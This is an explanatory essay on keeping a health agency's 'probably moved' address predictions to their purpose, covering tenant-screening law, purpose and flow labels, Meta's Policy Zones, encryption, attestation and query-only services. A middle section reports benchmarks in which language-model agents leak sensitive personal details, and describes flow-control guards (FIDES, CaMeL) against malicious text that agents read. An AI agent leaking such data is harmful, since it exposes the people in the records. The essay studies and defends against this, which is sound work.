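The House voted in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took up the bill. Similar bills were pending in 2026.

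Their prospects are tied to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the National Security Agency collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. Reformers have tried to attach a ban on purchases to its renewal, because supporters of surveillance badly want the law renewed. In June 2026, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension, as CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports, and a short extension then failed in the House, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

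Section 702 expired that month, but existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The lapse does not limit data purchases, because agencies do not rely on Section 702 to make them.

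### The firm's request for "probably moved"

Suppose a rental applicant signs the tenant-screening firm's consent clause, and the firm sends the signed clause to the health agency and asks for the applicant's flag. Medicaid rules might then allow the agency to release the flag, if a clause in a rental form counts as valid consent.

The firm would not have to certify anything to the agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because the agency is not a consumer reporting agency. It might become one if it regularly supplied flags for a fee. The Act does not count a report of the sender's own dealings with someone, such as a returned letter, as a consumer report, but this exception probably does not cover a model's guess at a new address. Even if the agency supplied flags free of charge, it would have duties as a "furnisher". It could not send information that it had reasonable cause to believe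 was inaccurate, and it would have to investigate disputes. Sending "moved" when the model had found only "probably moved" would risk breaching these duties.

The landlord certifies to the firm that the report will be used only to screen an applicant. The firm must verify this before it supplies a new customer, perhaps by checking that the landlord really lets property. After that, it need not investigate each search unless it has reason for suspicion, so a landlord could look up a former partner and might not be caught.

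The firm must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", but this would not make the flag useful. The improved model from earlier flags 90% of movers and 2% of others. If half of all rental applicants have already left the address the health agency holds, about 98% of the flags on applicants would be right. But people applying for a flat tend to be moving anyway, so the flag would not help a landlord judge whether they pay the rent. Some courts treat a misleading report as inaccurate even if it is literally true, but an applicant would have to sue to benefit from this, and the flat would be let to someone else before the case was decided.

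The Act's protection then depends on who buys next and what the firm calls the product.

| Buyer | What it buys | What it must promise under the Act | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | A report containing the flag | To use it only for screening the applicant | The firm |
| Another screening company | The same report, to resell | To name the final user and purpose, and get the same promise from its own customer | Each seller checks the next buyer |
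| Marketing company | Names and new addresses | Nothing, if the firm is right that these are only identity data | Nobody |
| Immigration agency | Name, addresses and employer | Nothing | Nobody |

The case in the last row would undo the health agency's refusal to give the immigration agency the predicted address, and the Act would not require anyone to tell the applicant.

The health agency should therefore refuse the firm even when the applicant has signed. If applicants want to prove where they live, the agency can send them a letter confirming the address they gave, and they can decide whether to show it to the landlord. The letter would contain no prediction, and the firm would have no flag to resell.

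## Enforcing a purpose inside the system that produces the output

Refusing the tenant-screening firm keeps the "probably moved" flag inside the health agency, but many people and programs there can still access it. The fraud unit might use it to choose whom to investigate, or an analyst might feed it into a new model whose scores go to other agencies. Laws and agreements work only if people follow them, so the agency can also set up its databases to block forbidden uses.

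### Matching each request to a purpose

Ordinary access control depends on who is asking, so it might let clerks in the mail team open the address table but not clerks in payroll. Purpose-based access control also depends on the reason for the request. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) describes a version in which staff label each item of data with the purposes it may serve and, if necessary, the purposes it may never serve. Every request must name one purpose, and the database releases the item only if that purpose is allowed and not prohibited.

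The purposes form a tree, with the most general at the top. If a shop's customer allows marketing, the label also allows every purpose beneath it, such as phone or email marketing. A prohibition applies to the purposes both below and above it. If the customer refuses email marketing, the database also rejects a request for "marketing" in general, because the person making it might send emails. A request for phone marketing still succeeds.

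A label can cover a table, a column, a row or a single cell. Row labels would be useful to the health agency, since only some enrolees ticked the box that let it share their flags with the election office. The checks also take little computation, because the software stores each set of purposes as a string of ones and zeros and compares a request with a label using only two simple operations.

It is harder to find out why someone really wants the data. Byun and colleagues considered letting users state a purpose, having the institution assign a fixed purpose to each program, and having software work out the purpose from the user's job, the data and the time of day. They chose the first option and conceded that it depends entirely on users' honesty. An agency that lets staff type a purpose code therefore has to audit the codes.

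A fixed purpose suits the flag better. Only the program that prints renewal letters needs the predicted addresses, so the agency can let only that program read them. An officer who wanted the list would have to get someone to change the program, which is harder than typing a false reason. But this works only for a program with one narrow job.

The design also stops working once the database has released an item. An analyst who opens addresses for billing can save them in a new table that has no label.

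### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control passes the labels on data to whatever people or programs compute from it. The result must be at least as restricted as every input. If the labels list allowed purposes, the software keeps only the purposes that all the inputs share.

Suppose the health agency may use claims records for care, billing and fraud control, and address history for billing and fraud control. If it builds a score from both sources, it may use that score for billing and fraud control. An analyst then adds doctors' notes to the score, which the agency may use only for care.

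| Data | Care | Billing | Fraud control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address history | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score built on claims and addresses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors' notes | Yes | No | No |
| Score built on all three | No | No | No |

The agency may not use the new score for anything, even though it was allowed to use each input for some purpose. The notes may have barely affected the score, but the software cannot measure their effect, so it applies every restriction.

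Engineers call this build-up of restrictions label creep, and it gives people a reason to relax labels. The analyst has a finished score and a deadline, and the quickest solution is to add "fraud control" to the label on the notes or mark the score as no longer sensitive. Some changes like these are reasonable. A count of appointments across the whole state reveals almost nothing about any one patient, so the agency can lift the notes' restrictions from it. But if labels block a lot of harmless work, staff will get used to overriding them, and nobody will look closely at the overrides that could cause harm.

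Whoever answers for the promise the agency made when it gathered the notes should make this decision, not the analyst or the fraud unit, since both want the score. Here that is probably the privacy officer, advised by doctors who know what patients would stop telling them. The officer should first ask how much worse the score is without the notes. If the difference is small, the analyst can leave them out. If it is large, the officer still needs a legal basis, because changing a label does not remove legal limits such as those on addiction treatment records. When two institutions supply the data, each should control its own labels.

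The rule can also be too lax. Under it, a pregnancy prediction like Target's would be as free to use as the shopping records behind it. An output inherits the restrictions on its inputs, but it gets no new restriction when combining those inputs reveals something new. Someone at the health agency should therefore also label each new kind of output, for instance by limiting the flag to renewal letters.

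### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta uses information flow control on a very large scale through a system called Policy Zones. Meta (2024) explains the system with an invented rule that staff may use banana data for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. Engineers label the source of the data. When a program reads from that source and writes somewhere else, the software checks whether the destination has the right label. At first it only records violations, so that a new rule doesn't break working products. Engineers resolve each violation by labelling the destination, blocking the flow, or recording that no banana data passes through (Meta calls this last option reclassification). They then switch the software to enforcement, and it blocks any new violation.

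Meta (2025) reports that the system controls access to millions of datasets in its data warehouse and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. One label covers information about messages, such as delivery times. If engineers train a spam filter on this information, the filter and the temporary files created during training get the same label. This is close to what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want for trained models, but it applies only inside one company. Developers can also override the label the software infers for a training job.

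Policy Zones cannot analyse the code in some programs, so Meta keeps the data for those programs in separate stores. Its first rules were also so elaborate that engineers could not understand why the system had blocked them. The company switched to simple labels and moved the difficult cases into reclassification, where each label has its own rules and experts may review the request. The labels are easier to use, but the protection depends heavily on how well people handle the exceptions. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists label creep and reclassification among the main challenges.

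Meta's figures show how often the software checks a flow, not how often it decides correctly. The outside evidence is older and mostly explains why Meta needed such a system. In a 2021 document that the news site Motherboard published the next year, Facebook's privacy engineers wrote that they could not confidently make promises such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". In 2023 the FTC said that an independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. Neither source shows how well Policy Zones works now, which an auditor could test by planting fake records with a strict label and looking for them in places they should not reach.

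Copying Meta's approach would take a lot of engineering time. Meta took years to connect the software to its main systems, and a complicated rule can require work from hundreds or thousands of engineers. The health agency has far fewer systems, so it could start with the one database that holds the flags. A harder problem is that Meta controls all the computers involved, whereas the health agency does not control the election office's.

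### What it means to act for a purpose

In all these systems, "fraud control" is only a label that the software compares with another label. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) lists this lack of meaning among the most serious problems with purpose rules. An officer can open a record under the label "fraud control" and then use it for something else, and the check will still have passed.

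*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. An auditor cannot see the plan, but can work out what someone who cared only about the permitted purpose would have done and compare that with the logged actions.

In their example, a hospital doctor takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice that he owns. The hospital allows this only for treatment. Nine times out of ten, the doctor can make a diagnosis immediately from the X-ray. Otherwise the practice can run a special test, which produces a diagnosis 80% of the time. The auditor gives 12 points for a diagnosis and none for sending the X-ray, and multiplies the points by a discount γ, assumed here to be 0.9, for each step of delay.

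The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is then:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here r is the points earned immediately, P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and V is the most points the doctor can expect from there. The sum covers every possible next situation. An action fits the purpose if no other action in that situation has a higher value. Unless the action is to stop, its value must also be above zero, which rules out pointless steps.

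| X-ray | Action | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose now | 12 |
| Clear | Send it, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | Send it | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 |

If the log shows that the doctor sent a clear X-ray, and a second opinion would not have helped, the auditor can conclude that he was not acting only for treatment. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it fits the purpose of treatment even if the test then failed.

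The same test would work for the election office. A clerk who opens a flag and posts a notice is following a plan to post notices. Opening the flag again after the voter has answered falls outside that plan, because a second look does not help get a notice posted.

Tschantz and colleagues also checked whether people understand "purpose" this way. They asked 187 people recruited online about a case worker who shares a medical record under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker planned to save money and the treatment succeeded, 71% said the worker had broken it. Most respondents therefore judged by the plan rather than the result, although the questions mentioned plans explicitly and may have encouraged this.

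The biggest weakness is that an improper motive can lead to the same actions as a proper one. A doctor who wanted only the fee would also have sent the unclear X-ray. A log can therefore prove a violation but almost never compliance. Tschantz, Datta and Wing concluded in an earlier version of the work, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), that this justifies banning conflicts of interest and separating duties, even if work becomes somewhat less efficient. A hospital might forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices. The same reasoning suggests that ICE officers who receive tax addresses for criminal cases should not also make civil arrests, because a log of address searches would look much the same for both.

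The definition also works poorly when someone has two purposes at once. In the 2011 version, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would drive to either one, but he can attend both only by flying. Neither the lecture nor the meeting alone explains his flight to Washington. Many officials are in his position because they work under several mandates.

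The test would also flag honest people who plan inefficiently, and someone has to build the model it uses. One calculation, meant to find out when a doctor may read the record of someone who is not yet a patient, took a laptop 12 hours, even for a simple model in which the doctor remembers only the last three things he did. In a smaller model of a hospital where the chance of seeing that person next was 1 in 10,000, reading the record was justified only if it improved treatment about 9,700 times as much as an equal amount of general study. No doctor would do this calculation before opening a file, but a compliance officer could turn the result into a simple rule, such as not opening a record without a reason to expect the patient. This is probably the best use of the theory, because staff can follow the rule and auditors can check it without a model.

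### Language models that read everything

Suppose the health agency gives its staff a language model assistant that can search claims, addresses and doctors' notes and write letters. Its tasks together require all these files, so the agency cannot limit it to a single purpose. The agency can instead instruct the model to use each fact only in ways that fit the setting it came from. Researchers have tested how well models do this, usually with Nissenbaum's contextual integrity as the standard.

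According to *MPCI-Bench* (2026), early tests gave models written scenarios and asked whether sharing the information would be appropriate. A model can answer such questions well and still reveal too much when it writes an email, so newer tests measure what agents do. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching a database or sending a message. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that work across several applications and must share some information while withholding the rest. This is fairer than only counting leaks, because an agent that shared nothing would leak nothing but would be useless.

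In CIMemories, a 2025 test by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, models write messages with access to detailed personal profiles. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of the sensitive details after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks. The figure reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Telling models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

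*AgentCIScope* (2026) found the same pattern, with repeating each task five times raising the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. Agents were also much better at protecting obvious identifiers, such as credit card numbers, than information that is sensitive only in context. This is a problem for the health agency, because a predicted address looks harmless unless the reader knows that it came from a list of people with public health insurance.

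Agents can protect privacy better if they plan first. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a design in which the agent considers who will receive the information, and what they could infer from it, before acting. This cut privacy failures at individual steps by 53% to 80%, but it also made the agents less useful, to a degree that varied by model. That reduction may still leave too many leaks. If an agent originally failed at 10% of steps, the design would reduce this to between 2% and 4.7%. A ten-step task would then have an 18% to 38% chance of at least one failure, assuming the failures were independent.

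The agency's assistant may also exchange messages with another institution's assistant. *Loose Lips* (2026) introduces a test for such conversations that varies the prompt, the model and the number of turns. The number of turns matters when the institutions have conflicting mandates, because the other institution's assistant can keep requesting information.

### Checking what an agent does

The agency can avoid relying on the model's judgment by putting ordinary software between the agent and its tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes one such design, FIDES. The software labels each piece of data the agent reads and combines the labels for everything in the agent's context, which is the text the model is currently processing. Before the agent uses a tool, such as one that sends an email, the software compares the combined label with the rules for that tool.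 If they conflict, it blocks the call, and the model cannot override the block.

Labels can list permitted readers instead of purposes. In *Flowsh* (2026), data may leave only if every recipient is on the list. Suppose the assistant reads a predicted address that the agency's staff and its mailing contractor may see, then opens a doctor's note that only clinical staff may see. If it tries to send the address to the contractor, the software blocks it because the contractor may not see the note. The address did not come from the note, but the software cannot tell which parts of its context the model used. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the only safe assumption at present is that every restriction on the inputs applies to the output.

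Label creep happens faster here than in the earlier example, because one careless search can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a remedy that FIDES shares with another design, CaMeL. A second model reads the restricted text in isolation, and the main model handles the result without seeing what it contains, so the main model's context stays free of the restriction. CaMeL's developers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That loss is modest, but the rules in that test were meant to stop attackers, and a health agency's rules might block more ordinary work.

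Someone still has to decide when a restriction can be lifted. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives part of this job to another model, which receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and approves the message only if the two are unrelated. This could free the address in the example above, since it has nothing to do with the doctor's note. But the model could not approve a message about the note itself, however good the reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that people can approve such releases, and notes that better planning can reduce the number of requests they get. Fewer requests would help because staff who face dozens a day may well approve them without reading.

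These designs are a poor defence against the agency's own staff. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes, like the earlier work it builds on, that the user is trustworthy and the danger comes from malicious text the agent reads. But when mandates conflict, the danger may come from the user. An official who is allowed to see the addresses could ask the assistant for all of them, and a list of permitted readers would not stop that official from using them to help the immigration agency.

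The agency could help enforce the purpose by giving the assistant a tool that posts a renewal letter to an enrolee's predicted address without displaying the address, and no tool that exports addresses. If the official asked for the list, the assistant would have no way to produce it. The mailing contractor would still receive the addresses, and its computers would not have to follow the labels unless the agency sent the data in an encrypted package or to a machine that could prove what software it was running.

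## Keeping control after the output has left

When the health agency sends a "probably moved" flag to its mailing contractor or the election office, the agency's labels don't go with it, so the agency needs a way to limit how the flag is used on the recipient's computers. The options range from a written warning, which a recipient can ignore, to a service that answers the recipient's questions without handing over the output.

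### Written caveats

A caveat is a written condition attached to an output, such as "investigative lead only". Adding one takes almost no effort and is possible on any system that can display text. But it only works if the recipient reads it, accepts it and does the extra work it requires.

The best evidence on whether recipients follow limits on the use of a shared output comes from face recognition. The software compares a picture, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and lists the people who look most similar. Many police departments instruct officers to treat a name on the list as a lead and to find other evidence before arresting anyone. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 departments that used the software, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments were not detailed enough to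 show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the other 23 departments, 15, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly against their own policies.

Those 23 were the departments with detailed records, and the count does not separate departments that did this once from those that did it routinely. The figures therefore show that many departments with such a rule have broken it, but not how often officers ignore the caveat. At least eight of the people arrested after a match were innocent. Fortune's *police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that police did not check alibis in six of these cases and did not collect key evidence in five. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* later put the number of wrongful arrests at more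 than a dozen.

Christopher Gatlin's case shows how a caveat can fail even when an officer looks for more evidence. After two men beat a security guard near St. Louis, a detective ran a blurry image of one attacker, in a hood and surgical mask, against more than 250,000 mugshots. The city's policy called such results "nonscientific" and said they should not be the sole basis for any decision. The detective therefore showed Gatlin's photo, with five others, to the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered very little. The guard first discarded Gatlin's photo, then chose it after another detective encouraged him to picture the men in stocking caps. The complaint said only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor, and prosecutors dropped the charges only after a judge threw out the identification.

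The detective's second piece of evidence, the witness's identification, may not have been independent of the first. The software had picked Gatlin because he looked like the man in the picture, and a witness might well pick him for the same reason. Anyone who read only the complaint would not have known that a caveat had applied, just as the word "verified" hid the points behind Diaz Ortiz's gang score.

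A caveat has more force if someone checks it at the next decision. Detroit paid $300,000 to settle with Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested, and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before they seek a warrant for someone identified by AI. Courts may start to require this too. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.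 *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers elsewhere who still treated a list of candidates as grounds for arrest.

### The warnings Wisconsin requires

Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin after a report to the judge had included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. He argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), an opinion that California Courts (2024) has republished, the state's supreme court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also warn the judge that:

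- the company treats the method as a trade secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk people
- some studies suggest that the tool may wrongly rate minority offenders as high-risk more often
- nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin
- the state's corrections department was meant to use it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing

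The last warning is about purpose limitation. The score was made for one institution's decisions but was then used for another's, and the court allowed this on condition that judges knew what it was made for. The court also wanted the warnings updated as evidence came in, which is a sensible rule for any caveat about accuracy.

It is hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed a limit on using a risk score. At sentencing, Loomis's judge cited the risk assessment as one reason to think he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without it, and the supreme court accepted that. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who agreed with the result, wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Nobody else can check which of the two a judge did, and the judge may not know either.

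Engel and Grgić-Hlača's *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to a summary published by Max Planck Law, the warnings changed people's estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and how confident they felt, but not whether they would grant bail. Putting the warnings in plain language made almost no difference. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, feedback and rewards for accuracy, people followed the advice less, but mainly when it was closer to the truth. The participants were not judges, who might do better because they have training and must give reasons.

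One explanation is that people start from the number they see and adjust too little. In another experiment, researchers showed people the same defendants with COMPAS scores lowered or raised by up to three points on a ten-point scale. People's own ratings averaged 3.9 with the lowered scores and 6.0 with the raised ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, also concludes from recent experiments that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

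The label in the health agency's agreement, "predicted address, not confirmed", is still worth having, because careful clerks can allow for errors only if they know the address might be wrong. But the agency shouldn't release anything on the assumption that the label will stop a careless or determined recipient from misusing the address.

### Originator control and handling codes

Intelligence agencies strengthen caveats by requiring recipients to ask permission. A US agency can mark a document ORCON, short for "originator controlled". Recipients may not pass the document on, or copy material from it into a report for others, without the originating agency's consent. A language model's summary of a marked document would also need consent, because it would contain material from the document.

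The rule depends on the recipient wanting to keep receiving intelligence. An agency that breaks it may get less next time, and its staff can lose their security clearances. Intelligence services in different countries follow a similar custom, although they cannot punish each other's staff.

Canadian police did not follow the custom in the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer. They gave US agencies their whole database from a terrorism investigation without the usual caveats, and wrongly described Arar as an Islamic extremist suspected of links to al-Qaeda. In 2002 American officials detained him in New York and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian judicial inquiry concluded in 2006 that the Americans had very likely relied on the police information. Although the police shared records and an officer's judgment rather than AI outputs, the judgment had the same weakness as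 an AI flag, because the people who received it could not see how little evidence supported it. Nobody can know whether the Americans would have honoured a caveat, but it would have required them to ask permission, and the request might have led someone in Canada to check the description.

A court in the receiving country can also override the originator. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London published a summary of what American officials had told British intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The foreign secretary had objected that this would break the originator's control, but an American court had already made similar findings public. Originator control can also harm the public, because the 9/11 Commission blamed the sense of ownership behind it for agencies failing to combine their warnings.

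Europol, the EU's police agency, marks restrictions on information with short codes instead of sentences. A national police force that sends it information can add H1, which forbids using the information as evidence in court without the sender's permission; H2, which forbids passing it on without permission; or H3, which introduces any other condition. Under Europol's 2016 regulation, senders can also add restrictions later, and Europol must comply. Software can enforce codes more easily than sentences, for example by blocking the forwarding of anything marked H2, but codes do little to stop an officer from reading the information aloud to a colleague elsewhere.

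Senders also grade what they send, using a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (always reliable) to C (mostly unreliable), with X for sources whose reliability nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 to 4, where 4 means that the source did not know the information first-hand and nobody can corroborate it. These grades work poorly for predictions, because a model's grade only makes sense together with the group of people it was tested on. The health agency's improved model might earn a B for its flags on enrolees but would deserve a C in the election office's monthly check, where movers are much rarer.

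### Packages that ask permission to open

Caveats and codes rely on the recipient to follow them, but encryption can require the recipient to request access before reading anything. In 2002 IBM researchers proposed "sticky policies", which would travel with customer data from one company to the next. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard then designed a version in which a trusted third party held the key and released it only to a recipient that met the policy.

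The best-developed system of this kind is the Trusted Data Format, which began at the US National Security Agency. US intelligence agencies have a published specification for it, the company Virtru sells products based on it, and OpenTDF is a free open-source version. A related format is meant for sharing between NATO allies. These systems mostly protect emails and documents, but they can protect a flag in the same way. To seal a flag for the election office, the health agency's software would do the following.

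1. It creates a random key for this flag alone and encrypts the flag with it.

2. It writes the policy, for example that four named clerks may open the flag, and uses the random key to calculate a short code from the policy's text. Someone who changed the policy without the key could not calculate a matching code.

3. It encrypts the random key so that only the agency's key server can unlock it. The encrypted flag, the locked key, the policy and the code go into one file, which the office can keep anywhere.

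When a clerk opens the file, the computers carry out an exchange:

1. The clerk logs in. The clerk's computer makes a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and sends the public one to the server with proof of the login, the locked key, the policy and the code.

2. The server unlocks the random key and recalculates the code. If the code does not match, someone has altered the policy, and the server refuses.

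3. The server checks whether the policy allows this clerk to open the flag, and records the request.

4. If it does, the server encrypts the random key with the clerk's public key and sends it back. Only the clerk's computer can unlock it, and it then decrypts the flag.

The server never receives the flag itself, so an outside company could run it without learning who has moved. To revoke access, the agency removes a clerk's permission on the server. The file stays on the office's computers, but the clerk's next attempt to open it fails. The server can also enforce several clauses of the agreement. It can refuse requests from day 61, stop each clerk after 50 flags a day and give the agency its own log, so the agency need not rely on the office's.

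Encryption depends on the recipient's computers running the software as designed. If a clerk uses an altered program that saves the random key, revoking access to that flag has no effect. In 2016 Martin Grothe and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum showed that someone with view-only access to a document protected by Microsoft's rights management system could remove the protection completely. A clerk can also photograph the screen, which takes no skill. The office normally vouches for its own staff's logins, so it could let someone else use a clerk's account. If the server fails, nobody can open anything, so this design suits a letter about voter registration better than a warning about a child in danger.

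### Machines that prove what they are running

Attested computing guards against an altered program. Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of memory that even the computer's administrators cannot read, and can prove to an outsider which program is there. This suits the mailing contractor, which needs the predicted addresses only to print envelopes.

1. The agency and the contractor agree on a program that prints envelopes, never displays or saves an address, and deletes each one after printing. The agency calculates the program's fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program.

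2. The contractor loads the program into the sealed memory on its own machine. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.

3. The agency sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the program's fingerprint and the program's public key. The random number stops the contractor from sending an old report.

4. The agency checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker and compares the fingerprints. If they match, it encrypts the addresses with the public key and sends them.

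The agency could also combine this with encrypted packages by having its key server demand such a report before it releases a key.

Companies already use attestation at scale. When the messaging app Signal looks up which of a user's contacts have accounts, the user's phone checks that Signal's servers are running the published code before it sends any phone numbers. Apple uses a similar check for AI requests that are too large to run on a phone. Both companies own the machines, want to prove that they can't see the data, and have reputations to protect. A contractor that wants to keep the agency's business is in much the same position.

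An attestation report proves which program is running, not that the program is safe, so a program that mistakenly writes addresses to a log would pass every check. Researchers have also broken the chips' protections. In 2018 they used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel processors, which would let an attacker forge reports. Intel issued fixes. In 2025 TEE.fail showed that a device built for under $1,000 and placed between the processor and the memory could be used to extract signing keys from current Intel machines. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their chips protect against.

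That exclusion would matter little if a neutral cloud company owned the machine, but it matters a great deal when the recipient has the machine in its own building and wants to use the data for something else. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty technical ways of governing AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. That study is about AI services rather than shared data, but the problem is the same, since whoever controls a machine can try to falsify its attestation. A mailing contractor would probably not open its server to steal addresses, but an intelligence service might.

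### Answering one question

The strongest measure is for the institution that produced the output to keep it and answer only a narrow question about it. The FBI's background check for gun sales has worked this way since 1998. A licensed dealer submits a buyer's details and receives one of three answers: proceed, denied or delayed. The dealer doesn't see the criminal or medical record behind a denial. If the sale can proceed, the FBI must destroy the buyer's identifying details within 24 hours. In England, a government service uses records from several departments to tell councils whether a family qualifies for free school meals, without giving them the family's income.

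Both services use records, but answering queries instead of handing over the data suits predictions even better. The health agency can apply its own threshold, correct errors centrally and stop at any time, and no recipient's database will list someone as "moved" when the prediction was only "probably moved". The recipient only has to be honest about why it is asking, but some may not be. A gun dealer, for example, could run a background check on a job applicant or a neighbour, which the rules forbid. Buyers must sign a form for each sale, so an inspector can look for checks with no matching form.

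A narrow answer can also reveal a lot. A dealer who receives "denied" learns that the person is probably on a short list of people legally barred from owning guns, and an election office that receives "yes, we have a new address" would learn that the voter has public health insurance.

Repeated questions can reveal what the agency withholds. If the agency agreed to confirm whether someone's predicted address was in any area the requester chose, the requester could ask about half the state, then half of the half that contained the address, and so on. Each answer halves the number of possible addresses, so 23 questions would be enough to find one among eight million. The agency should therefore fix the question, for example as "Is this exact address still current?", so that a requester who doesn't know the address has to guess it. It should also limit how often anyone may ask about the same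 person.

The service must also check who each answer is for. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly got round local bans on face recognition by covertly asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. The officers who ran the searches were allowed to use the software, but they passed the results to officers who were not. If the health agency lets the police ask about named suspects, it should require a case number and the name of the officer who will use the answer, and refuse requests made for anyone else.

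### Marks that trace a leak

Marks that show where an output came from help the producing institution find out who broke the rules, but they do not stop anyone from using the output.

Provenance standards such as Content Credentials, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, attach a signed record of who made a file and how. A recipient can then check that a summary came from the health agency and that nobody has changed it, but copying the text into a new document leaves the record behind. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the output. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly shifts which words a language model chooses, in a pattern that software can detect later. Thorough paraphrasing weakens the pattern. A short text leaves the model too few word choices to form a detectable pattern, and an address leaves none.

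A list needs another kind of mark, such as the invented people that owners of mailing lists have long added. The health agency could put ten invented entries into a list of 1,000, using different ones for each recipient and addresses it controls so that nobody visits a stranger by mistake. If a marketing letter arrives at one of these addresses, the agency knows whose copy has leaked. A random half of the list has about a 99.9% chance of including at least one invented entry, but a random 50 names have only about a 40% chance. A recipient might also spot the invented people by comparing the list with another database and finding that they are missing from it.

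Even fast tracing can come too late to contain a leak. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a secret National Security Agency report on Russian election hacking. By then, investigators had found that six people had printed the report, and police had arrested one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, who had emailed the site from a work computer. If the "probably moved" list reached the immigration agency, the health agency could identify the source and stop sending it flags, but immigration officers would still have the addresses.

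### A measure for each requester

None of these measures can stop a person who has read an answer from acting on it or repeating it. The choice therefore depends on how much harm one reading can do. A limit on copying helps a great deal if the harm comes from using thousands of flags at once, but no control after release will help if a single correct answer is enough to cause it.

The election office belongs to the first group. A clerk who uses one predicted address to post one notice harms nobody, but the office might copy the whole list onto the roll or remove voters because of it. The best choice is still for the agency to post the notices itself. If the office insists on posting its own to enrolees who have consented, the agency should send each flag as a separate encrypted package, with the four named clerks, the daily limit and the 60-day expiry set on its key server. If the office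 cannot install the software, a page on the agency's website that shows a clerk one flag at a time would give nearly the same control. Attested computing would add little, because the clerks have to see the address anyway.

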